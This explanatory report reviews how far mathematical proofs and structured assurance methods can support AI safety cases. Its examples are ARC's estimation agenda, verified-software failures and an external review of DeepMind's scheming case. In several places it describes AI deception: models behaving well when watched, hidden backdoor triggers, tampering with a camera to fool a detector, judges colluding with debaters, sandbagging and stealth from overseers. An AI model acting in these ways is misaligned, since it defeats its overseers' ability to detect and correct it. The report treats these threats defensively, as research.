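The case n = 10 shows why the property is surprising. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send roughly one in 1,024 of them to an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none there is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because the final zeros become ones.

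If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies that every true claim of the form "this circuit never does that" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. The weaker condition lets V accept explanations that only make P plausible. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has the property about 37% of the time. V has to accept all of the circuits that have it, and since no visible feature distinguishes them from the other 63%, V will also accept many of those.

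This is a problem for a safety case because the second condition concerns random circuits, and trained networks are very different from random circuits. Even if the conjecture is true, V could accept an explanation of why a network never behaves in a certain way when it sometimes does.

### What counts as evidence for it

ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. So this row of the trace will probably never have the status "proved".

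There are also other kinds of evidence. Eric Neyman, who wrote up the conjecture, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, looking at a circuit immediately showed why it had the property. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple informal reason for them. A possible exception is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but the group found no simple reason why it should be true. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised this exception, and ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his objections to readers.

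One unexplained coincidence would not refute the principle. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. Only more coincidences than chance would produce would count against the principle. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to test, because someone has to decide how many possibilities there were.

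The wording of a conjecture can also change. ARC's first version was about circuits that return 1 on every input, and V could have satisfied it by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. ARC says it would revise the current version if someone found a similar trick. As with the debate theorem, a trace should record which version it uses.

Finally, the conjecture is not a premise of the safety claim in the way that the debate theorem is. It is about reversible circuits, not the neural networks that would be deployed. A forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for belief in ARC's agenda, and the group might change direction if the conjecture were false. But the safety claim needs an explanation of only one network, which might exist even if some unusual circuit has none. The step from circuits to networks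 is an argument by analogy. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) tries to make the analogy closer by replacing random circuits with random neural networks.

A tracer could therefore replace the conjecture with a weaker one that covers only networks produced by ordinary training. But weakening a conjecture doesn't always make it much more likely to be true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions. If any of those stronger versions is false, the weak version or the extra assumption is false too.

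### Finding the explanation

The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't give a way to find explanations. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a more practical conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. The conjecture is that for any type of network, there should be an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network of that type, estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time.

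The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. If it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, gets 1 each time, and has an explanation that predicts an average of 0, it should return 100/2ⁿ, whereas extrapolating from the sample would give 1. Such extrapolation is dangerous when the model may have learned to behave well whenever it might be under test.

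A further version of the principle says that an algorithm monitoring the training can produce the explanation using an amount of compute proportional to that used for training. ARC would consider doubling the compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them after training would be hopeless, so the algorithm has to monitor the training itself. But developers often continue training from an older base model, and then the algorithm can't monitor the earlier training. Matolcsi says that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

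He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so the explanation has to take this as given. If it also takes as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it will miss a deceptive model. The search can also make the opposite mistake of explaining too much. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and a search for the best explanation could use up its budget deriving gravity to link them.

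One reply is that training already sorts facts into those to memorise and those to derive, without anyone specifying which are which, so a search run alongside training could sort them the same way. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because training sorts facts by what improves the model's performance, whereas the search must explain scheming reliably even when that has no bearing on performance. An ARC researcher later agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem, and that the group should work on it in parallel to some extent.

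ARC is open about how early this work is. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi says his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he puts it at about zero.

### Estimating very rare outputs

An explanation can estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer samples than direct sampling would need. In ARC's example, a detector flags an output only if three conditions hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold once in 10¹⁸ outputs, and about three million samples are enough to work this out. But if the model has learned to bring about all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion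 times the estimate. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the search finds connections of this sort.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran ARC's first experiments on language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They took small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with one to four layers. For inputs from eight distributions, including English and Spanish text, they estimated how often the model would rank a particular unlikely token (a word or part of one) first. They compared two approaches:

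- Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects the count for having looked there.
- Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and reads the probability off its tail.

Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. For two of the models, the better importance-sampling method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 and 6.9 for always guessing the same number. An importance-sampling method came first on all eight distributions for both models. These early results count against ARC's approach, though not decisively, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. ARC gives the example of a model that turns dangerous when its input contains the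 prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, so a search is unlikely to find such an input.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests another method that works on internal activity, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The probability we need to estimate for the imaginary assistant is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than 1 in a billion.

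ARC itself moved to simpler networks. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts from the means and covariances of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, without running the network. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure how far the activity has drifted from a normal distribution.

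For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that time proportional to n/ε² is enough for their method on average over random weights, if ε² is at most of order 1/n² and the activation functions are polynomials.

They also tested the method on rare events, in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which are so low that this many samples would usually contain no such event. It continued to outperform every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

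However, these networks were untrained. The method drops high-order statistics, some of which may matter a great deal in a trained network. Even on random weights, its most detailed version did worse than sampling when the network had eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator's advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC has since opened a public contest for better estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

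Even a proof of the matching sampling principle wouldn't establish the safety claim, which needs an estimator that does far better than sampling on trained networks. If an event has probability p, a method that only matches sampling needs about as much time as 1/p runs of the model before its typical error is smaller than p. For the assistant, 1/p runs is a thousand years' worth of answers. ARC expects a much better estimator to be possible because of how much structure trained networks have, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

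### The catastrophe and the inputs

ARC would define a catastrophe as an output that a detector flags, where the detector might be a group of trusted AI models that investigate the output at length. The detector doesn't have to be fast enough to check every answer in use. The claim that it flags fewer than one output in 10¹⁵ is then a mathematical statement about two networks and a distribution of inputs. The trace also needs a step from what the detector flags to what is actually catastrophic, and this step could fail because a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

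The proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the camera shows that the diamond is still there. The explanation "The AI is competent and its job is to keep the diamond on camera" fits the picture equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the camera. But people often rely on such explanations, as when they expect a shop's staff to have stocked the shelves. Matolcsi never found out which explanations of this kind ARC would accept. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and its author adds that he can't begin to say how it would work.

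The distribution of inputs poses a different problem, because analyzing the weights cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to estimate this from samples because users' questions, unless someone has poisoned the data, have not been designed to fool examiners, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This is sensible for common questions but weaker for rare ones. If users type a dangerous prompt once in a trillion questions, a sample of a billion will almost certainly not include it, and a distribution fitted to that sample could make the prompt look far too unlikely.

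### The table of steps

| Step | Kind | Support so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising facts about circuits have short explanations that an algorithm can check | Proof | Examples from mathematics, small circuits | Argued |
| Trained networks of real size have such explanations too | Hypotheses | Analogy with circuits | Argued |
| An algorithm can find them at about the cost of training | Bounds | Analogy between training and explaining | Argued |
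| The developer runs it from the first step of training | Training | None | Open |
| The estimates are accurate for very rare outputs | Bounds | Tests on small transformers and random networks | Argued |
| They stay accurate when the developer trains the model to lower them | Training | None | Open |
| The detector flags every real catastrophe | Terms | None | Open |
| The modelled inputs match those in deployment, including rare ones | Lasting | Reasoning about simple distributions | Argued |
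| A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable | Enough | None | Open |

The data supporting the fifth row come from other networks, and only reasoning connects them to the assistant. The sixth row is easy to overlook. Training a model to lower an estimate rewards making the model safer, but it also rewards any change that makes the estimate too low. ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate under this training but doesn't have one yet.

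A less ambitious safety claim would depend on fewer rows of the table. Developers could use the estimator only as an alarm and investigate whenever its estimate rose during training. They would have to show that the alarm catches some dangers that their tests miss, which doesn't require an explanation of the whole network or an estimate accurate to one part in 10¹⁵. They could also leave the estimate out of the training objective, which would remove the sixth row. But the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence of safety, so the case for deployment would have to rest mainly on other evidence.

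## Which assumptions failed when proved software and cryptography were deployed

No developer has yet published a safety case based on an alignment theorem, so nobody knows which of the theorem's bridging assumptions would fail in practice. But programmers and cryptographers have long relied on proofs, and several researchers have studied what went wrong.

### Bugs in the code around the proof

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to stay consistent with one another even if one crashes. The protocols for this are hard to program correctly. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes of such systems, and each has a correctness proof checked by computer. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs across the three, found by reading the code and running it under simulated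 network and disk faults.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the proof checker had crashed |

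The shim layer is the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The proof assumes that this code behaves in certain ways, and in all eleven cases it didn't. Verdi's server relied on each client's request arriving whole, but a network can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. Chapar's algorithms need a reliable network, yet its shim sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds as long as the communication properties in their formal model do, but their own shim violated those properties.

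One of the eleven bugs was in code generated from the verified program itself. A function that lists missing log entries calls itself once per entry, and it ran out of stack memory when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof covered the list the function returns but not the memory it uses.

Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, have had similar trouble. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If a program has only one correct output and the compiled versions produce different ones, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

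One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. In one case the compiled program evaluated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC chip. One instruction has a 16-bit field that can't hold a number below −32,768, and CompCert put −44,432 in it. The model's designers had left out the limit because they assumed, without proof, that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject such numbers, and it did.

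### Specifications that leave something out

A correct proof can establish less than its readers think. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code so that a server no longer detected repeated requests. If a client resends "add 1" because the first reply got lost, such a server adds 1 twice. The altered program still passed verification, because the specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their understanding of linearizability, the property they had proved, doesn't include that requirement. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear. But anyone who understood the term differently could have relied on a guarantee that the proof didn't provide.

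A test program in Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post about a new photo could also see the photo. Its assertion checked for the post instead, and the program reached that assertion only if the post was visible, so the assertion could never fail.

The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) describes a case where this happened to the whole specification. A designer had a formula meant to express the security of his operating system. The post's author proved that every function satisfies the formula, so proving that the operating system satisfied it would have established nothing. The designer calmly replied that they would have to find another formula.

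Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking the program to see whether verification then fails. A tracer can test an alignment theorem in a similar way by describing a system that meets every hypothesis and still does the harm in question. In the debate trace, for instance, an agent whose answers are all correct can still leak information through its choice of arguments.

Cryptographers have argued about specifications for two decades. "Provable security" usually means a proof that anyone who could break a system, in some defined sense, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argued that the theorem-proof paradigm "is of limited relevance here" and often leads to misleading papers. By the 2007 journal version, they had softened this to "often of limited relevance".

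Koblitz and Menezes's later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), collects fifteen years of such critiques. It discusses side channels and the padding in SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, under the heading of inadequate definitions. A side channel leaks information through something the definition leaves out, such as how long a computation takes. Padding is filler that brings a message up to a standard length. If a server responds differently to badly padded messages, an attacker can use the responses to learn about the messages' contents, however strong the cipher is.

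They also discuss tightness, which corresponds to the "bounds" entry in the checklist of bridging assumptions. Suppose the hard problem takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the proof turns any attack of T steps into a solution of 2⁵⁰T steps. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) steps, and a single modern machine can run that many. The theorem is true and the problem may be as hard as everyone believes, but the proof gives a user very little assurance.

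Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critics' claims "utterly wrong" and attributed them to philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. His essay opens with an engineer's remark that you can build a cabin without foundations, but not a lasting building. *Breaking provably secure systems*, also by a theorist, said the critics had made some serious points. The examples give a tracer good reason to check definitions against real attacks, but they don't show that the proofs were wasted effort. A written definition that visibly omits padding makes the padding problem easier to find.

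### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Verified neural networks are the closest of these cases to AI safety. The property usually verified is robustness, which means that every image within a small distance ε of a given image gets the same label. Most verifiers model the network as calculating with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result.

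Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to construct counterexamples. They took 64 images that a verifier had certified and adjusted the brightness of each until the verifier only just certified it. Then they looked for a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. They did this for five standard ways of carrying out the network's calculations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from a single method, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. So whether a certificate was true could depend on which library routine the developer used.

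In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on details of the computer's arithmetic, such as its precision or the order of additions. One network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics chip processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of these networks. They point out that verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because it checks the theoretical network rather than the deployed one, whose output can change with the order of additions.

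Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that does calculate exactly and has a machine-checked proof. Let m be the lead of the network's top score over a competing one, and let L bound how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. The certifier accepts an image if

m > Lε

for every competing label. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the top label stays on top with 0.5 to spare. Rounding can falsify the certificate only if it uses up that 0.5, plus whatever safety margin there is because L is an overestimate.

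On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less, whereas the standard ε for the network that classifies handwritten digits is 0.3. No certified test image failed at the standard distances. Murray then altered the digit network's weights so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false, as were 7.9% of the certificates for a network that classifies colour photographs.

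The certifier's calculations are practically the same in both situations because they don't account for rounding. For the ordinary networks, the assumption that rounding doesn't matter was true by luck. A safety case that addresses exploration hacking can't rely on luck, because it has to allow for a model that exploits weaknesses in the argument.

Murray's remedy is to require m to exceed Lε by a proved bound on the effect of rounding. The new certifier rejected all the certificates that the counterexamples had refuted, and it rejected few sound ones except on colour photographs. It still assumes a standard form of rounding and covers only networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding of their own. Szász and colleagues expect any practical verifier to need strong assumptions of this sort about the computer.

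### Errors in proofs and in the tools that check them

Some published proofs were wrong, as the first debate theorem was. The journal version of *Critical perspectives on provable security* has a table of major security claims whose proofs contained fallacies, beginning with OAEP, a way of padding messages for public-key encryption. Cryptographers later found a valid proof for the version that uses RSA, so the bad proof didn't mean the system in common use was insecure.

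Machine checking catches errors of this kind if the proof checker runs. IronFleet's distribution included a checker that crashed on startup because its libraries were incompatible. The build tool read only the first message in the output, which mentioned no errors, and missed the second, which reported the crash. It therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. This bug and the other two in the tools were all outside the part that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues suggest regularly giving the tools a false claim to check that they reject it.

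AI systems now write some of these proofs. Murray developed his in Rocq, a proof assistant, with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks every step, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check whether the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems are the right ones, so he audited those himself. An AI also wrote the certifier he ran in the experiments. This is a Python program outside the proof, so somebody has to establish by other means that it does what the theorem describes. Most of the bugs in the three distributed systems were in unproved code of this sort.

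### Whether anyone had written the assumption down

The most careful public list of assumptions belongs to seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls access to everything else). Its proof reaches down to the C code and, on some chips, to the binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven assumptions:

- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM chips, is correct.
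- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code manages caches and similar hardware correctly, without side effects on the kernel.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The kernel's own use of virtual memory meets conditions that the developers identified by hand.
- No other device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.
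- The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak.

The list adds two assumptions about the proof itself, namely that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly. An earlier paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since removed that assumption for some chips by automatically verifying the compiler's output.

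The proof checker enforces part of this list. According to a reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the whole proof fails unless every piece of C code that the kernel calls has either a proof or an explicit assumption. But the fifth assumption has no such check, so readers have to trust that seL4's developers found all the necessary conditions. For the sixth, whoever installs the kernel has to verify the drivers of any device that can write directly to memory.

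The developers know that the seventh assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. In a trace, the argument for "secrets do not leak" would fail at this assumption. The developers keep the proof useful by claiming only that secrets do not leak through the channels the model includes.

Some of the assumptions that failed elsewhere had been written down too:

| Assumption that failed | Kind | Written down beforehand? |
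|---|---|---|
| Chapar's network is reliable | Hypotheses | Yes, in the formal model |
| Verdi's server has enough stack memory | Hypotheses | No |
| IronFleet's specification rules out repeated execution | Terms | No, but its developers knew that it didn't |
| CompCert's network of unproved front-end steps is correct | Hypotheses | Outside the stated scope of the proof |
| The certified network calculates with real numbers | Hypotheses | Yes, by the certifier's developers |

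Most of the failed assumptions were about what surrounds the proved part. Writing an assumption down didn't prevent its failure, as Chapar's network and the certified networks illustrate, but it would have given a tester something specific to check. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that target only the specification, the shim layer and the tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The targeted parts usually total a few hundred lines of code, in projects of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

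### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in how the three systems implement their protocols and found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they found 12 such mistakes among 555 bugs. The comparison is rough, since the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users to report problems.

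The results for CompCert are more striking because Csmith put all the compilers through the same kind of test. It found bugs in the middle end, the part that optimises the program, of every compiler except CompCert. After about six years of processor time, it could no longer make the version of CompCert then under development produce wrong code. These results cover only part of the C language, because Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions. For seL4, the proof rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows and memory leaks, as long as its assumptions hold. The seL4 paper cautions, however, that users may expect things of the kernel that no proof yet covers.

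Proofs work so well partly because of redundancy. A verified component can violate its proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one. For example, IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognise repeated requests, but its servers did so anyway. None of the five bugs in specifications and tools made the existing servers misbehave, but all eleven shim bugs did, because a single mistake in the shim was enough.

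In a mailing-list thread on the *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. None of these studies makes that comparison. They support the claim that proofs remove certain faults, but not the claim that a proof was the best use of the money.

### How far the comparison carries over to alignment

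These are only a few cases, and they reflect where researchers looked for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their study's scope partly explains why the failures are concentrated at the interfaces.

A larger difference is that software has a specification and an execution model. The C standard defines what most programs should do, and a chip's manual describes each instruction. When CompCert's front end had bugs, its main developer could extend the proof to cover more of it. A trained network also has an execution model, at least for its arithmetic, which is why Murray could prove a bound on rounding. But nobody has a formula for "does not sabotage research" that a proof could cover. A formula that looked right might be true of every model, like the one for the operating system.

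The record also has no counterpart to some steps in an alignment trace. Four of the 21 rows in the debate table concern whether training reaches the equilibrium, a question that doesn't arise for a proved compiler because it isn't trained. The interfaces in that trace are also harder to test in isolation than a few hundred lines of code, because they include the judgement of human experts and the behaviour of a research agent that may be more capable than those experts.

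## Recording the doubt at each step: assurance deficits, defeaters and outside review

The debate trace labels both of its rows about judges "argued". The label doesn't show what might be wrong with the reasoning behind them or how much an error would matter. Safety engineers have several methods for recording both, which are easiest to compare when applied to the same step.

Take the claim that the simulated human judge is accurate enough. To make it definite, suppose the research agent's developers claim that the judge gives the right verdict on at least 99% of the subclaims it receives during training. Suppose they have also run the trial debates in mathematics that the sketch proposes, and the judge was wrong on 8 of 2,000 subclaims with known answers. (All these numbers are invented.)

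### A separate argument for confidence

Safety arguments tend to mix claims about the system with reasons for believing the evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), say this often makes the arguments long and rambling, with weak points that are easy to miss. They propose writing two linked arguments: a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument, which explains why a sceptic should believe the safety argument. "The judge is right on 99% of subclaims" belongs in the safety argument, while "two mathematicians checked the answer key" belongs in the confidence argument because it is about a test rather than the system.

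Assurance claim points connect the two. Each one labels a link in the safety argument where the author asserts something that needs defending. The link can be an inference from some claims to another, a piece of context such as a definition or a list of hazards, or the use of evidence to support a claim. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary insulin pump. The context in its safety argument includes a definition of a "commanded" infusion as one the patient requested. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the definition may not make clear whether an attacker's command counts.

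For the simulated judge, the links might look like this:

| Link | What the developers assert | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | If human experts are right on 99.5% of subclaims and the model disagrees with them on at most 0.5%, the model is right on at least 99% | Whether both rates hold for the same set of subclaims |
| Context | The developers' description of the subclaims covers everything the judge will see | Whether the debaters, who choose the subclaims, will find new kinds |
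| Evidence | The 2,000 verdicts in mathematics show that the judge is accurate | Whether it is as accurate on research proposals, which have no answer key |

The last column lists assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence in part of the argument. For each link, the confidence argument has to show that there is positive support for the assertion, that its author has looked for deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. For evidence, Hawkins and colleagues ask for this twice, to show that the evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate. They expect trustworthiness to be easier to show in general, and it is here, because the developers can check that they tested the right version of the judge and that nobody altered the results. It's much harder to show that mathematics is a suitable test for a judge of research proposals.

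A deficit is not yet evidence against the claim. If the developers filled the gap, they might find that the judge is just as good on research proposals, or that it is terrible. Listing deficits shows them where to look for counter-evidence, a search that could otherwise go on forever. Hawkins and colleagues describe four ways to reduce a deficit, which for the third row might be:

- Change the design, for example by sending any subclaim unlike those in the trials to a human expert.
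- Change how people use the system, for example by giving the agent only mathematical questions.
- Change the safety argument, for example by adding evidence from independent attempts to replicate the agent's research.
- Gather more evidence for the confidence argument, for example from trial debates about past experiments whose results the judge hasn't seen.

Some deficits will remain, and a developer may accept one if the effort already spent on it is in proportion to the risk. The developer must justify this in the confidence argument by showing that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument doesn't depend much on the point in doubt. For the pump, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Hawkins and colleagues would accept it on both grounds, since nobody has reported such faults and tests of the finished pump would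 reveal errors in the document.

Neither ground applies to the third row of the table. Every debate relies on the same simulated judge, so the argument depends heavily on it. The mathematics trials provide little evidence about whether experts share a bias about research proposals, so the developers can't claim that counter-evidence is unlikely. Under the method's rules, they should reduce the deficit or narrow the claim.

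Hawkins and colleagues also recommend looking for deficits that several lines of argument share. In the debate sketch, for example, the agent's judges and the judges used for the separately trained checker may have the same bias. A trace that lists the two safeguards in separate rows could hide this.

The evidence for the method itself is thin. Its inventors report clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but only from "preliminary experience". They concede that a large case may have too many links for each to get its own confidence argument. In that case, they say, the arguments that reduce risk the most should take priority.

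### Counting the doubts that somebody has eliminated

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, starts from the doubts. It draws on Francis Bacon's idea that we gain confidence in a claim by ruling out the ways it could be false, rather than by collecting cases in which it was true. Testing the judge on 20,000 mathematical subclaims instead of 2,000 would measure its accuracy in mathematics more precisely, but would not reduce the doubt about research proposals.

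A first list of defeaters for the judge, sorted by what they attack, might contain five:

| What it attacks | Defeater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Human experts are too optimistic about new safety schemes, and the judge has learnt this from them | Open |
| Claim | The judge colludes with a debater | Open |
| Inference | Accuracy in mathematics doesn't carry over to research proposals | Open |
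| Evidence | The judge saw the test problems during its own training | Eliminated: the developers wrote new problems |
| Evidence | The answer key contains errors | Eliminated: two mathematicians checked every answer |

Confidence is then written i|n, where n is the number of defeaters identified and i the number eliminated. The score here is 2|5.

If a reader points out, as a commenter on the sketch did, that debaters might steer the judge toward kinds of questions nobody has considered, the confidence score falls to 2|6, even though the judge is no worse than before. A developer who wants a good score therefore has a reason to stop looking for doubts.

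A defender can reply that 2|5 was too favourable and that the new score corrects it. The notation also keeps both numbers, so a reader can tell 3|3 from 20|20, whereas a percentage would show both as 100%. This is a fair defence of what the score means, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Removing it requires someone other than the developer to do some of the search for defeaters.

The score also gives every doubt equal weight. The two eliminated defeaters were the easiest to deal with, and any of the three open ones could overturn the claim even if the developers eliminated the others. Calculating with weighted doubts is a separate problem, and without weights the list of defeaters is more informative than the score.

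### A standard without a score

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method replaces the score with a standard called indefeasible confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains this standard as the absence of any credible doubt that could change the conclusion. A later case study by Barrett, Bloomfield and other colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), divides the assessment into a positive view, a negative view and a view of residual doubt.

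In the positive view, an assessor checks that the deductive steps are valid, that the side-claims hold in the real world, and that the evidence supports the claims attached to it. To weigh evidence, the assessor asks whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Eight errors in 2,000 are much more likely from a judge that is accurate in mathematics than from one that isn't. But a judge with a bias about research proposals would probably score just as well on mathematics as a judge without one, so the result provides little evidence for the claim the developers need.

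The negative view is a deliberate search for defeaters, as in eliminative argumentation. The assessor then considers the doubts that remain. If two careful mathematicians checked the answer key, a rare misprint might still have survived, but it would only change 8 errors to 7 or 9. The developers can record it as a residual doubt and explain why they accept it. They can't do the same for the possibility that human experts share an optimistic bias, because it is credible and could overturn the conclusion. The step fails the standard until somebody deals with the bias or limits the claim to mathematics.

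A trace with as many open rows as the debate trace clearly fails this standard too. That verdict is right, but a nearly finished case could get the same verdict as one that has barely begun, so a developer would still want the list of defeaters to decide what to do next.

### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conducted an outside review of the case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

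Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. Later, two of them examined every element of the argument. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. Their list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted half of them:

| What the defeater attacks | Noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
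| The main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm | 0 | 1 |
| The branch arguing that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | 5 | 6 |
| The branch arguing that the model lacks at least one of these | 5 | 3 |

Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means knowing enough about one's own training, deployment and oversight to use that knowledge. DeepMind's own defeaters include that an AI may act faster than its overseers, that economic pressure may weaken oversight, and that the model may have deliberately done badly on the tests (sandbagging). The reviewers added others, including that most tests covered the model alone, whereas a deployed model has tools and memory that could compensate for its weaknesses.

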